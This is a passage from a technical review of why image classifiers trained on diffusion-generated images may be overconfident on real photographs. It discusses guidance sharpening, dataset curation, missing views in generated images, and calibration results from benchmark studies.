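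Confidence could also go wrong, less dramatically, for the same reason. If every photograph is unfamiliar to a synthetic-trained model, its confidence on photographs is an extrapolation, and Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments suggest that extrapolated confidence can take almost any value. Hekler and colleagues give a reason to expect it to be too high. They tested networks on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs and on two collections that differ from the original test set. Confidence generally rose relative to accuracy, whatever the network's design. On the milder of the two collections, the ECE of the older networks rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points. These networks had learned from real photographs, with whatever blur and clutter those contained, and a change in the source of the images was still enough to make them more overconfident. If the same thing happens when a model moves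 from generated images to photographs, ambiguity is not needed to explain overconfidence about the dusk shape.

How badly a given model is affected may depend on luck. In a two-dimensional example, Odunlami and colleagues gradually moved the generated data away from the real data and trained many networks at each distance. At one distance, the best networks still classified real data as well as possible, while the worst did no better than chance.

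One reply is that a network can detect a difference without using it to tell cats from bears. Odunlami and colleagues found that error rates on generated and real images were correlated across 90 ordinarily trained networks from 14 families. For images from Qwen-Image, one error rate accounted for 92% of the variation in the other. They also proved that if a network's output cannot change abruptly between similar images, it must correctly classify any real image close enough to a generated one that it gets right with a clear margin. Both results concern errors, so they leave open whether the networks' confidence transfers as well as their accuracy.

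Singh and colleagues found that synthetic-trained models were mostly well calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which ought to be as unfamiliar to these models as any other photographs. This is a more direct problem for the unfamiliarity explanation, and it is also a problem for strong sharpening. A defender of the unfamiliarity explanation could answer that hidden differences matter only when the visible evidence for a class is weak. That version is hard to distinguish from missing ambiguity, since both predict good calibration on clear photographs and overconfidence on the dusk shape.

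### Benchmarks without ambiguous photographs

People remove ambiguous pictures from photographic datasets as well. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 had instructions to leave a picture out if in doubt, and the makers of ImageNet required several paid labellers to agree before they included one. Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this practice into a simple model. S people label a picture independently, and each picks class c with the true probability p(c|x). The picture enters the dataset only if all of them pick the same class. Since they all pick c with probability p(c|x)^S, a picture that survives the filter carries the label c with

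probability of label c = p(c|x)^S / sum over all classes k of p(k|x)^S

For example, if S = 3 and a picture shows a cyclist with probability 0.7 and a pedestrian with probability 0.3, all three people answer "cyclist" with probability 0.343 and "pedestrian" with probability 0.027. The picture therefore has a 37% chance of entering the dataset, and if it does, its label is "cyclist" 0.343 / 0.37 = 93% of the time. A classifier that learned perfectly from such data would be 93% confident in "cyclist", although the true probability is 70%. With seven labellers, the picture would enter the dataset only 8% of the time, and the learned probability would be 99.7%.

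The formula is the same as the one for ideal guidance, but with S in place of γ and no class constants. The constants are absent because agreement between labellers acts on one picture at a time. Without them, the leading class always stays in the lead.

The model assumes that labellers guess independently. People with similar habits may well guess alike. If they do, more ambiguous pictures will pass the filter, and the effective S will be smaller than the number of labellers. Still, CIFAR-10 looks heavily filtered. About 50 people labelled each test photograph for CIFAR-10H. They all agreed on almost half of the photographs, and at most two disagreed on more than three quarters.

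Aitchison tested the idea on Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many sets of weights instead of using a single set as ordinary networks do. Sets that fit the labels well and are plausible under a prior assumption get more influence. Researchers had noticed that these networks often predict better if the distribution over weights is sharpened, roughly as if each label counted several times, although in theory this should make predictions worse. Aitchison's explanation is that a label in a filtered dataset should count several times because it represents several people who agreed.

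One test used Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images each labeled by about 50 volunteers. Aitchison took one sample of 12,500 galaxies at random and another of the 12,500 whose labels agreed most, keeping the class balance the same. For each group, he trained networks on 2,500 images and tested them on the other 10,000. Sharpening cut the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies, but changed it by only about 20% on the random sample.

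A second test trained the network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10H photographs and evaluated it on the 50,000 in the usual CIFAR-10 training set. Sharpening helped a lot when the network learned from the single official labels, but far less when it learned from all the human votes. In a third test, on ordinary CIFAR-10, adding random errors to the labels removed the benefit and eventually reversed it.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, were more sceptical. They found no benefit from sharpening on CIFAR-10, or on a set of house-number photographs, once they stopped applying random crops, flips or contrast changes to the training images. Both datasets are curated, so Aitchison's theory would predict a benefit. They then simulated the labellers with a neural network and kept only the images on which S simulated labellers agreed.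 Sharpening still gave no benefit when they filtered only the training images, but it did when they filtered the test images as well.

They also repeated the CIFAR-10H experiment. Softening every official label by the same amount and counting each one 50 times removed the benefit of sharpening, just as human votes had. Using as few as ten votes per image also removed it. In their view, the total weight given to the labels matters, and the number of labellers doesn't match the amount of sharpening that works best.

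All these experiments measure how much a Bayesian network gains from sharpening. None measures calibration on ambiguous images, and the calibration errors that Noci and colleagues report are only for whole test sets. The experiments are therefore weak evidence on whether curation makes an ordinary classifier overconfident about the dusk shape. The lack of a benefit from sharpening on real CIFAR-10 also doesn't refute the formula, which follows from the filtering rule alone.

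The benefit depended on a filtered test set, which fits the formula fairly well. Sharpened probabilities are correct for images that passed the same filter as the training data, but too confident for images that didn't. A car's camera, for example, records images that labellers would have thrown out. Aitchison notes that for test images from the wild, each labelled by one person, the unsharpened probabilities are correct.

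### Filtering and guidance together

Curation would explain overconfidence without any reference to generated images, but it doesn't make guidance harmless. Suppose a generator has learned a filtered dataset exactly. Its class probabilities are then already the true ones raised to the power S and rescaled, and ideal guidance raises them again, to the power γ. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the result is the true probabilities raised to the power S × γ and rescaled, if the class constants are equal. For the dusk shape with its true probability of 0.60:

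| Training images | Power | Learned probability of cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered photographs, one random label each | 1 | 0.60 |
| Images generated at γ = 2 by a generator trained on unfiltered photographs | 2 | 0.69 |
| Photographs on which three labellers agreed | 3 | 0.77 |
| Images generated at γ = 2 by a generator trained on those filtered photographs | 6 | 0.92 |
| The same generator at γ = 7.5 | 22.5 | 0.9999 |

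A mild guidance scale that would do little harm by itself can thus do a good deal on top of filtering.

The multiplication applies most directly to generators trained on curated collections such as ImageNet. Text-to-image generators learn largely from captioned pictures, and those captions don't require three people to agree. Someone who photographs a friend on a bicycle knows what the picture shows, even if it is blurry, and will caption it correctly. Such captions are close to single labels in the true proportions, which would put S near 1. People also delete unclear photographs before captioning them, but if they delete photographs of cyclists and pedestrians at the same rate, ambiguous pictures become rarer while the proportions of their labels stay the same.

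### Where the predictions differ

Each cause makes at least one prediction that sets it apart, if the models under comparison share an architecture and a training recipe:

| Cause of overconfidence | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Guidance sharpens the labels | Confidence on ambiguous photographs rises with γ, yet the model is calibrated on new images from the same generator. Adding clear photographs to the training set doesn't help much. |
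| The network fits one-hot labels too closely | Overconfidence grows with extra training after accuracy has levelled off, and it appears on new images from the training source, whether real or generated. |
| Photographs are unfamiliar to the network | Clear photographs are affected as well as ambiguous ones, and adding clear photographs to the training set removes much of the problem. |
| Curation removes ambiguous photographs | Models trained on photographs grow more overconfident on ambiguous inputs as S rises, with no generator involved. |

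The easiest test is to run the model on new generated images, because this requires no photographs or human votes. If a model trained on synthetic images is overconfident on these too, it has probably fitted its labels too closely. If it is well calibrated on them but overconfident on photographs, the cause could still be sharpening, a gap between the classes or unfamiliar input.

Varying γ does not cleanly isolate the effect of typical-looking images. Pfrommer and colleagues' model suggests that stronger guidance also exaggerates class features, which could make real photographs more unfamiliar to the vision model. A rise in confidence with γ could therefore come from either typicality or unfamiliarity. Clear photographs can serve as a control. If the vision model's confidence exceeds its accuracy on those too, and by more at higher γ, unfamiliarity is the more likely cause.

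To separate the effects of curation and guidance, a developer could train one classifier on a photographic dataset and another on images from a generator trained on the same dataset. The developer could then test both on photographs that many people have labelled, and estimate the power to which the vote shares must be raised to match each model's probabilities. If only curation matters, the power should be the same for both models. If guidance also acts, and is ideal, the power for the synthetic-trained model should be γ times as large, for example 6 instead of 3 if three labellers had to agree and γ = 2.

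## Whether generated images leave out difficult views

Several experiments have found that generated images are less varied than photographs, but it is much less clear which kinds of images are missing. For example, if a generator always drew dogs facing left, its images would be much less varied, but they could still include dogs that are half-hidden or ambiguous.

### Rebuilding photographs from noise

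Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023), in *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, turned real photographs into generated images by degrees. They used CIFAR-10 and a diffusion model that had learned from the same photographs and takes 100 steps to generate an image. The procedure was:

1. Add noise to a photograph, up to the level at which the generator would have t steps left.
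2. Run the generator for those t steps to remove the noise.
3. Train a small standard classifier on the rebuilt images and test it on real photographs.

When t is small, the generator replaces only fine detail. At t = 100, it starts from pure noise, so nothing of the photograph is left.

| Denoising steps (t) | Accuracy on real test photographs |
|---|---|
| 0 (real photographs) | 89.5% |
| 30 | 88.8% |
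| 50 | 87.4% |
| 70 | 85.8% |
| 100 (fully generated) | 84.2% |

Accuracy and recall both fell at every stage. Recall is the share of real photographs that lie within the region of a network's feature space that the rebuilt images fill. Similar images sit close together in this space. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the fully generated images clustered in the middle of the real distribution and reached little of its outer edge. Trucks rebuilt from the halfway point filled some areas where fully generated trucks were scarce.

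They also showed the rebuilt images to a classifier trained on real photographs and measured the entropy of its output, which is low when most of the probability goes to one class. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a 95:5 split has 0.20. Entropy fell as t rose, so the classifier recognised images more easily when the generator contributed more to them. The test did not measure how confident a model trained on synthetic images would be on real photographs.

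The generator and the classifier learned from the same photographs, so entropy may also have fallen because the generated images resemble pictures the classifier had already fitted. CIFAR-10 had few ambiguous pictures for the generator to leave out, because its labellers had excluded doubtful ones. Most of the five-point drop in accuracy therefore probably comes from other kinds of missing variety.

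Hidden traces seem a weaker alternative explanation here than in You and colleagues' experiments, where detection was usually near-perfect. Yamaguchi and Fukuda's pixel-based detector scored only 56% and their frequency-based detector 59%, though a stronger detector might have done better.

### Why denoising doesn't have to narrow the range

Yamaguchi and Fukuda explain their result by how diffusion models generate images. Each step follows the score, which points towards more probable images, so they argue that many steps move an image towards the mode, the most probable point of the distribution. The kind of sampler they describe also adds fresh noise, which moves images away from the mode, but they suspect that the noise doesn't fully offset the effect of following the score.

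In theory it does. The update rule they cite is

new x = x + (δ/2) × score + √δ × random noise

where δ is the step size. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, for which the score at x is −x. With δ = 0.1, the pull multiplies every x by 0.95, which shrinks the variance from 1 to 0.9025. The noise then adds 0.1 and brings it back to 1.0025. The tiny excess comes from taking steps of finite size and vanishes as they get smaller. Without the noise, repeated steps would indeed squeeze everything onto zero.

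*Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* cites a classical result that an unguided sampler reproduces even a complicated training distribution exactly if it starts from the right noise, uses the exact scores and moves in continuous time. Under these conditions, if 1% of the training photographs show a dog from behind, so will 1% of the generated images. Real generators don't meet these conditions because a network only estimates the scores, the sampler takes a limited number of steps, and developers usually add guidance.

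Yamaguchi and Fukuda's sampling equations have no guidance term, so the likely causes of the drop in recall in their experiment are errors in the network and the limited number of steps. Network errors could well affect unusual views most, because the network can be badly wrong about a view that appears in only a few training pictures without raising the average training loss much. That explanation is a guess, since the experiment measured the drop in recall but didn't test what caused it.

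### The most probable pictures

A diffusion model's most probable picture of a dog may not be a clear, centred photograph. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that seeks out images that a diffusion model gives high probability density. It returned blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which it took over. The training data contained no cartoons, and an ordinary sampler never returned images with such high density.

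They also found that blurring an image raises its density. On a set of face photographs, the model's density estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in each image.

Ordinary samplers miss these images because there are so few of them. An image of a blank wall has a high probability density, but there are vastly more possible images of textured walls, and together they account for nearly all the probability. Pure noise shows the same effect. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the all-zero image has the highest density, but random draws lie about 55 units from it and practically never come closer than 50.

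A typical image therefore differs from an image of the highest density. Yamaguchi and Fukuda observed generated images crowding around the centre of a class in a classifier's feature space, which can happen without generators favouring the densest images. If generators did favour those images, their output should contain too much blur and too many blank backgrounds.

### Thirteen generators on one task

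Adamkiewicz and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that modern generators narrow the range. The table gives results for six of their thirteen generators, with class names as prompts and γ = 2. Random guessing among the 200 classes would score 0.5%.

| Source of training images | Release year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
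| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline isn't steady, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than its predecessor, but the newest generator was the worst of all thirteen. The classifiers did far better on new images from the same generator, so they had fitted their training images well. Networks trained to locate or outline objects showed the same downward trend. For object detection, the standard score fell from 20.2 with ImageNet photographs to 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 with Qwen-Image. A single segmentation model labelled both the real and the generated images for these tests, so incorrect prompt labels can't be the whole explanation.

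The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures scored 97.9% on new pictures from the same generator, which suggests that the generated classes hardly overlap, as the typical-image argument predicts. But it scored 9.9% on real photographs, and a lack of borderline training pictures can't explain that unless most ImageNet photographs are borderline. In the symmetrical two-class example, ideal guidance removed nearly all the borderline pictures without changing accuracy at all. The generated training set must also lack many clear pictures, or differ from photographs in some other way.

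Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured density and coverage to find out what had changed. Density here measures how heavily generated images are concentrated near real ones, and is unrelated to probability density. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby. Suppose seven of ten real photographs show a dog from the side and three show it from behind. A thousand generated images of dogs, all seen from the side, could have very high density but coverage of at most 70%.

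Accuracy on real photographs tended to be higher for generators with lower density and higher coverage. Many of the worst generators had high density, which suggests they kept producing the same few kinds of picture. But Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and Sana had both low density and low coverage, so their images were unlike real photographs rather than clustered around some of them. Stable Diffusion XL, for example, tends to produce art-like pictures from short prompts.

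The researchers measured coverage with features from CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text. A generated dog seen from behind might not count as covering a real one seen from the same angle if the fur or lighting looked different enough, so we can't use coverage to count missing views.

They also found that classifiers trained on photographs recognised generated images fairly well, while classifiers trained on generated images did badly on photographs. So the individual generated images must be recognisable, and much of the problem lies in the set as a whole.

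### Surfaces and fine detail

These training sets have problems besides missing views. Adamkiewicz and colleagues converted real and generated images into depth maps, which record how far away each point is and discard colour and texture. The gap between classifiers trained on generated data and those trained on real data was smaller for depth maps than for full images. The gap grew when classifiers saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which show surfaces but not shapes. With filtering, the gap was likewise larger for fine detail than for coarse structure.

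Part of this damage comes from compression. Many text-to-image generators work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end. The researchers compressed and expanded real photographs with the module from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained on the results:

| Classifier's input | Trained on untouched photographs | Trained on compressed and expanded photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 73.0% | 70.5% |
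| Fine detail only | 51.6% | 37.6% |
| Coarse structure only | 64.5% | 63.1% |

On whole images, compression alone accounted for 2.5 of the 27.5 points that separate Stable Diffusion 1.5 from real photographs. Its effect on fine detail was much larger. This supports the rival explanation that every photograph differs somewhat from a synthetic-trained model's training data, whether or not it shows a difficult view.

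### What longer prompts recover

A generator may leave out a view because it can't draw it or because the prompt didn't ask for it. Adamkiewicz and colleagues' second set of prompts, detailed descriptions of real photographs, helps to tell these apart. One describes two rugby players in a tense tackle, seen close up by a slightly tilted camera. With these prompts, coverage rose significantly, and so did accuracy on real photographs. Qwen-Image, which did worst when prompted with class names, was among the generators that did well with descriptions.

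The newer generators can evidently draw much of what they omit by default. They also need many different descriptions. When the researchers used 100 descriptions per class and generated five images from each, these generators gained less from additional images.

Descriptions improved structure much more than texture or fine detail, so part of the gap remained. The researchers call this a best case, because a developer who already has a photograph to describe for every image has less need of a generator. They give conflicting accounts of how the descriptions affected density.

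In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) tried to add variety without photographs by building a different prompt for each image from random modifiers such as "uncommon", "extremely small", "partially occluded" and "overexposed". The table compares this set with others they generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Spread is the average squared distance of images from the centre of their class in CLIP's feature space, relative to the same average for ImageNet's images.

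| Training images | Spread | Accuracy on new images from the same source | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class descriptions, γ = 7.5 | 41% | 98.8% | 26.3% |
| Class descriptions, γ = 2.5 | 69% | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| Random modifiers | 84% | 81.2% | 45.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 100% | 80.8% | 80.8% |

A classifier trained on images generated with random modifiers was right on only 45.3% of photographs, even though the classes in its training set were about as hard to tell apart as ImageNet's. If easily separated classes were the main problem, it should have done nearly as well as a classifier trained on ImageNet. The modifiers must therefore have added the wrong kind of variety or left other differences in place.

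Some errors came from prompts that didn't produce the intended object. "Drake" produced the musician instead of a duck, and "hammer" produced mostly nonsensical objects. But when the researchers clarified 105 such prompts, accuracy on photographs rose only from 23.0% to 26.3%.

### What guidance contributes

The first two rows of Marwood and colleagues' results differ only in the guidance scale, γ. Reducing it from 7.5, the generator's default, to 2.5 made the images more varied and raised accuracy on photographs by 17 points. The accuracy of an ImageNet-trained network on the generated images fell from 72.2% to 59.2%. Images at the default setting looked well lit, highly saturated and professionally composed.

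Reducing γ further, to 1, made the images largely incoherent and much worse as training data. An exact generator would produce images at γ = 1 as coherent as its training images, so Stable Diffusion's estimates must have contained substantial errors. Guidance reduces variety, but developers can't simply switch it off because it also makes up for such errors.

A low guidance setting doesn't prevent narrowing either. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used γ = 2 throughout, and Qwen-Image still did far worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so something other than the guidance scale must have changed between 2022 and 2025. They found that generators with higher scores for following prompts produced worse training sets from class names, possibly because a generator that follows prompts closely gives a bare class name its most standard reading. They didn't vary γ, so their results can't show how much mild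 guidance still contributes to narrowing.

*Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* provides the strongest theoretical support for the idea that guidance narrows classes. It proves that guidance can only raise a sample's probability of belonging to its intended class, and that this probability approaches 1 as γ grows. The proof compares guided and unguided samplers that start from the same noise. It assumes that each class has the same spread in every direction and that the class centres are nearly at right angles to each other, as random directions usually are in high dimensions. For two classes, the result holds wherever the centres lie.

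A second theorem shows that guidance never increases the entropy of the generated images themselves, a measure of how widely they spread. It needs no condition on the class centres but covers only deterministic samplers, which add no fresh noise during sampling. Lower entropy means less variety overall, but we can't tell from it whether the lost images were difficult.

The confidence result has an exception when three classes lie in a row, such as mopeds between bicycles and motorcycles. Guidance towards "moped" pushes each sample away from the nearer neighbour and back towards the middle. If γ is too high for the sampler's step size, the sample overshoots the middle and lands farther out on the other side. The moped class then splits in two, and its pictures end up closer to bicycles and motorcycles. Strong guidance could therefore create pictures between classes, or at least pictures with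 doubtful labels. How often real classes line up like this is an open question.

Pfrommer and colleagues predict which picture guidance favours. In their model it is the picture that the sampler produces when the starting noise is zero everywhere. Guidance magnifies the features of the class and then reweights each picture in proportion to

exp(−(γ − 1) / (2γ) × r²)

where r is the distance of the picture's starting noise from zero, scaled by the spread of the noise. At r = 2 the weight relative to the favoured picture is 0.37 for γ = 2 and 0.18 for γ = 7.5. However strong the guidance, it never falls below 0.14. The collapse towards one picture therefore has a limit, and the researchers prove a more general bound that allows for the way guidance changes the path from noise to image.

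They tested the prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, using prompts whose results split almost evenly at γ = 1, such as one for an animal that could face left or right. Starting from zero noise produced flawed images, so they removed only the coarse part of the noise to find the favoured picture. They generated 512 images per setting and had a vision-language model sort them. The share that matched the favoured picture grew with γ, but some variety remained even when γ was high.

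This is good evidence that guidance pushes images toward a standard composition. But an animal facing right is no harder to recognise than one facing left, so the experiment would need to be repeated on occluded, cluttered or blurred pictures to support the claim about difficult views.

### Occlusion

Several benchmarks test whether an image generator can draw one object in front of another on request. *DepthArb* (2026) compares five, which range from 70 to 1,000 test cases. Its own benchmark, OcclBench, has 310 cases with two to six objects each. Each case specifies where the objects are and which objects cover others, such as a guitar in front of the boy playing it.

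Poor results on such a test would show that a generator struggles with occlusion, but a developer who prompts with class names needs to know how often the object is partly hidden when the prompt doesn't mention it. Neither *DepthArb*'s comparison nor Adamkiewicz and colleagues' experiments measured this. Adamkiewicz and colleagues note that newer generators tend to show the main object clearly, but this is an impression from looking at samples.

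Marwood and colleagues asked for occlusion in some of their prompts, but they didn't report its effect separately from those of the other modifiers, and the generator sometimes ignored parts of a prompt. There is little theoretical reason to think guidance removes occlusion, since ideal guidance keeps images of a half-hidden cyclist as long as the visible parts make the class clear.

### Clutter

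The evidence on clutter is slightly better but still indirect. Adamkiewicz and colleagues observed that newer generators often place the object in the centre against a plain or blurry background. Marwood and colleagues tried several variations on the prompt "quail", including one that asked for a very small quail with many other objects visible, but the results still looked much like those for the plain prompt.

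Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, measured composition in four recent generators: HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. They gave all four the same prompts, based on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and outlined the objects with a segmentation model. Qwen-Image-2512's objects were substantially larger on average than those of the other generators, which leaves less room for anything else. HunyuanImage-3.0 used a wider field of view, so its objects looked smaller in the frame even though they were closer to the camera. Backgrounds also differed, and terms such as "people" and "walking" in the captions helped to identify HiDream's images.

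Clutter therefore probably varies a lot from one generator to another. Peng and colleagues mostly compared generators with each other, so their results don't show whether any of them produces less clutter than photographs contain. They did run 10,000 ImageNet photographs through a network trained to identify the generator from object outlines alone. The average probability for each generator ranged only from 21% to 30%, so none stood out as the closest match. But the four generators were the network's only options, so its output couldn't show that a photograph resembled none of them.

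A more direct measurement would be to run the same object detector on generated and real images and compare the number of objects it finds in each. None of these three studies reports such a count.

### Blur

Generated images contain blur, often in the background. Peng and colleagues found that "bokeh", a soft blur behind a subject in focus, was among the terms that best identified HunyuanImage's backgrounds, though only in the captions from one of their three captioning models. Bokeh makes the subject easier to pick out, whereas the motion blur that smears a cyclist across the frame of a car-mounted camera removes information about the class. Counting both kinds together could make a generated set seem harder than it is.

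Sharpness also differs between generators. Peng and colleagues identified the source of an image 94% of the time from statistics on edges and sharpness alone, compared with 25% for guessing. They didn't measure whether the main object was in focus.

The poor fine detail that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found doesn't show whether generated images leave out difficult views either. A generated dog can have unrealistic fur and still be in focus. Karczewski and colleagues' results imply that a drift towards high-density pictures would add blur, so a shortage of blurred subjects would need another explanation, such as a preference for attractive pictures in the training data.

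### Unusual viewpoints

Most of the evidence concerns viewpoint, and much of it comes from attempts to build 3D objects with image generators. *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines a common failure in which an object has a face on several sides. The failure occurs in a method that renders a 3D object from random directions and adjusts it until every view is plausible according to a text-to-image model. When the researchers classified the model's intermediate predictions by viewpoint, front views were overrepresented, even though the method samples camera directions evenly, because the model tended to predict front views for the side and back as well.

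They also sampled 10,000 random images from LAION-2B, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and sorted them automatically into front, side and back views. Front views dominated there too. They call this a pilot study, and discarded images that the sorting program marked as unclear, which may have removed some unusual views. *Twist and Compute* (2025) reports a related weakness in another 3D generator, Hunyuan3D, which starts from a single picture and does much worse when that picture shows an aeroplane, chair or car rotated away from its usual orientation.

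These results show that the models favor standard views, but they don't include a count of viewpoints in any generated training set. Photographs are also biased toward standard views. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) shows that two photographic datasets contain too many of them, because photographers tend to shoot from those angles. A generator that copied its training data exactly would be no more skewed than the photographs. The typical-image argument holds only if generated sets are more skewed than photographs.

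Guidance could add to the skew, since Pfrommer and colleagues found that it increases the share of images showing one favoured direction. But they chose prompts for which no direction was much more common than the others at γ = 1. Testing guidance on objects that the generator already shows mostly from the front would give more direct evidence about missing back views.

### Class ambiguity

The missing images that matter most to the argument are those whose class is truly ambiguous, and the evidence that generated images leave them out is suggestive but indirect. When Marwood and colleagues raised γ from 2.5 to 7.5, accuracy on new images from the same source rose from 91.0% to 98.8%. The two-class example predicts an increase. But some images at γ = 2.5 may be hard to classify because they are badly drawn, even if they don't resemble two classes.

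Yamaguchi and Fukuda's entropy measurements also can't separate ambiguous pictures from hard ones, so lower entropy on generated images could reflect a loss of either kind. The near-perfect accuracy on new images from Qwen-Image could also reflect either loss.

Researchers could measure ambiguity directly by asking many people to label generated images, as was done for photographs in CIFAR-10H, and comparing how often they disagree at different values of γ. Neither of these two studies collected such labels, nor did Adamkiewicz and colleagues. People would need to label the images without seeing the prompt. Otherwise, if a figure could be a cyclist or a pedestrian, they would probably choose whichever was in the prompt.

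## Whether synthetic-trained models are overconfident on difficult real images

Models trained on generated images could still be suitably unsure about difficult views in real photographs, even if image generators leave such views out. Few researchers have checked. Singh and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing four synthetic-trained models and nine trained on real images. They found worse calibration among the synthetic-trained models on one set of hard photographs, but they had no test set of ambiguous ones.

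### Four models trained on generated images

Two of the four models, ResNet-50 (an older and very common design) and ViT-B (a Vision Transformer), are ordinary supervised classifiers. The third, SynCLR, learned image features from 600 million generated images without class labels. Singh and colleagues then trained a final layer on ImageNet photographs to turn those features into class probabilities. The fourth, SynCLIP, learned to match 371 million generated images with their captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with the class names, so it needs no training on photographs.

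The researchers measured expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on ImageNet-R, which includes cartoons and sketches, and on ImageNet-A. The synthetic-trained models were mostly well calibrated on the ordinary photographs and, to some extent, on ImageNet-R. All the models were rather poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, though those trained on photographs generally did better. These results appear only in charts, so the exact size of the difference is hard to state.

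Singh and colleagues suggest that real datasets contain noise that prepares a model for such pictures. They didn't test this, but another of their experiments fits it. They damaged ImageNet photographs in ten ways and measured how often each model was still right:

| Photographs | ResNet-50 trained on photographs | ResNet-50 trained on generated images | ViT-B trained on photographs | ViT-B trained on generated images |
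|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 80.1% | 42.9% | 76.8% | 51.0% |
| Out of focus (near) | 64.6% | 27.3% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| Motion blur | 47.6% | 5.6% | 49.6% | 19.9% |
| Average of all ten kinds of damage | 53.0% | 14.4% | 53.6% | 25.4% |

Motion blur left the synthetic-trained ResNet-50 with about an eighth of its original accuracy, while the photograph-trained one kept more than half. Generated training images apparently don't prepare a network for blur. But the experiment doesn't show whether the synthetic-trained network lowered its confidence as the photographs got worse, and low accuracy alone doesn't make a network overconfident. A network that is right 5.6% of the time is well calibrated if its confidence is about 6%.

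### Recognising unfamiliar images

Singh and colleagues give exact figures for their test on unfamiliar images, which uses only the top probability. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher top probability to a random ImageNet photograph than to a random unfamiliar image, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs.

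| Model | Training images | Average AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million photographs | 0.86 | 60% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million generated | 0.70 | 86% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million photographs | 0.84 | 59% |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 0.74 | 76% |
| MoCo v3 (self-supervised) | 1.2 million photographs | 0.87 | 55% |
| SynCLR (self-supervised) | 600 million generated | 0.88 | 48% |
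| CLIP | 400 million photographs | 0.76 | 79% |
| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 0.72 | 76% |

The supervised synthetic-trained models did clearly worse than their counterparts, but not necessarily because they were too confident about unfamiliar images. AUROC depends only on how ordinary and unfamiliar images rank against each other, so a model that is unsure about ordinary photographs will also score poorly. The synthetic-trained ResNet-50 misclassified more than half of the ordinary photographs, so low confidence on those could account for much of its poor score.

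SynCLR's good results provide little evidence about the typical-image argument. Its final layer was trained on labelled photographs, so it could have learned to make less confident predictions wherever the features learned from generated images didn't distinguish two classes. SynCLIP is a better test because its probabilities don't depend on any later training on photographs. Its AUROC was only slightly lower than CLIP's.

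### Hard photographs with clear classes

The pictures in ImageNet-A are hard by design. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, describe how they assembled it:

1. Download photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr.
2. Discard any picture that either of two photograph-trained ResNet-50s classifies correctly, or for which either gives the correct class a probability above 15%.
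3. Limit each type of mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a lynx, to 15 pictures.
4. Select by hand the pictures that are clear and show only one of the classes.

The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Keeping only those the networks misclassified left 8,925, and limiting repeated mistakes reduced that to 1,452, from which they selected 80 by hand. Graduate students memorised the class list so that they could reject pictures that fitted more than one class. They also avoided classes that tend to overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee". The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of the finished set correctly.

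Hendrycks and colleagues thus deliberately removed ambiguous pictures, and by the sharpening argument, models should show little overconfidence on the rest. If a picture shows a dragonfly with probability 0.95, ideal guidance at γ = 2 raises the learned probability to 0.997, an excess of less than five percentage points. Poor calibration on ImageNet-A must therefore come mostly from failure to recognise the object. Views missing from the training images could still cause that failure, since ImageNet-A includes awkward scenes and backgrounds that mislead networks, but failing to recognise an object is different from being falsely certain about the ambiguous shape at dusk.

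The selection of test images also probably put the photograph-trained models at a disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues removed photographs that a photograph-trained ResNet-50 could recognise, and found that the remaining ones fooled other photograph-trained networks too. A DenseNet-121, for instance, was right about 2% of the time. They did not select images to fool networks trained on generated images. The photograph-trained models in Singh and colleagues' comparison were still better calibrated, which makes the result somewhat stronger evidence about hard inputs.

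### Poor recognition or too much confidence

A model's expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. Suppose two models have an average confidence of 50% on ImageNet-A, but one is right 30% of the time and the other 5%. Their ECEs are at least 20% and 45%. The second model is more overconfident, but only because it recognises fewer objects. To show that training on generated images makes a model lower its confidence less on difficult images, researchers would need to compare models of similar accuracy, or at least report confidence and accuracy separately.

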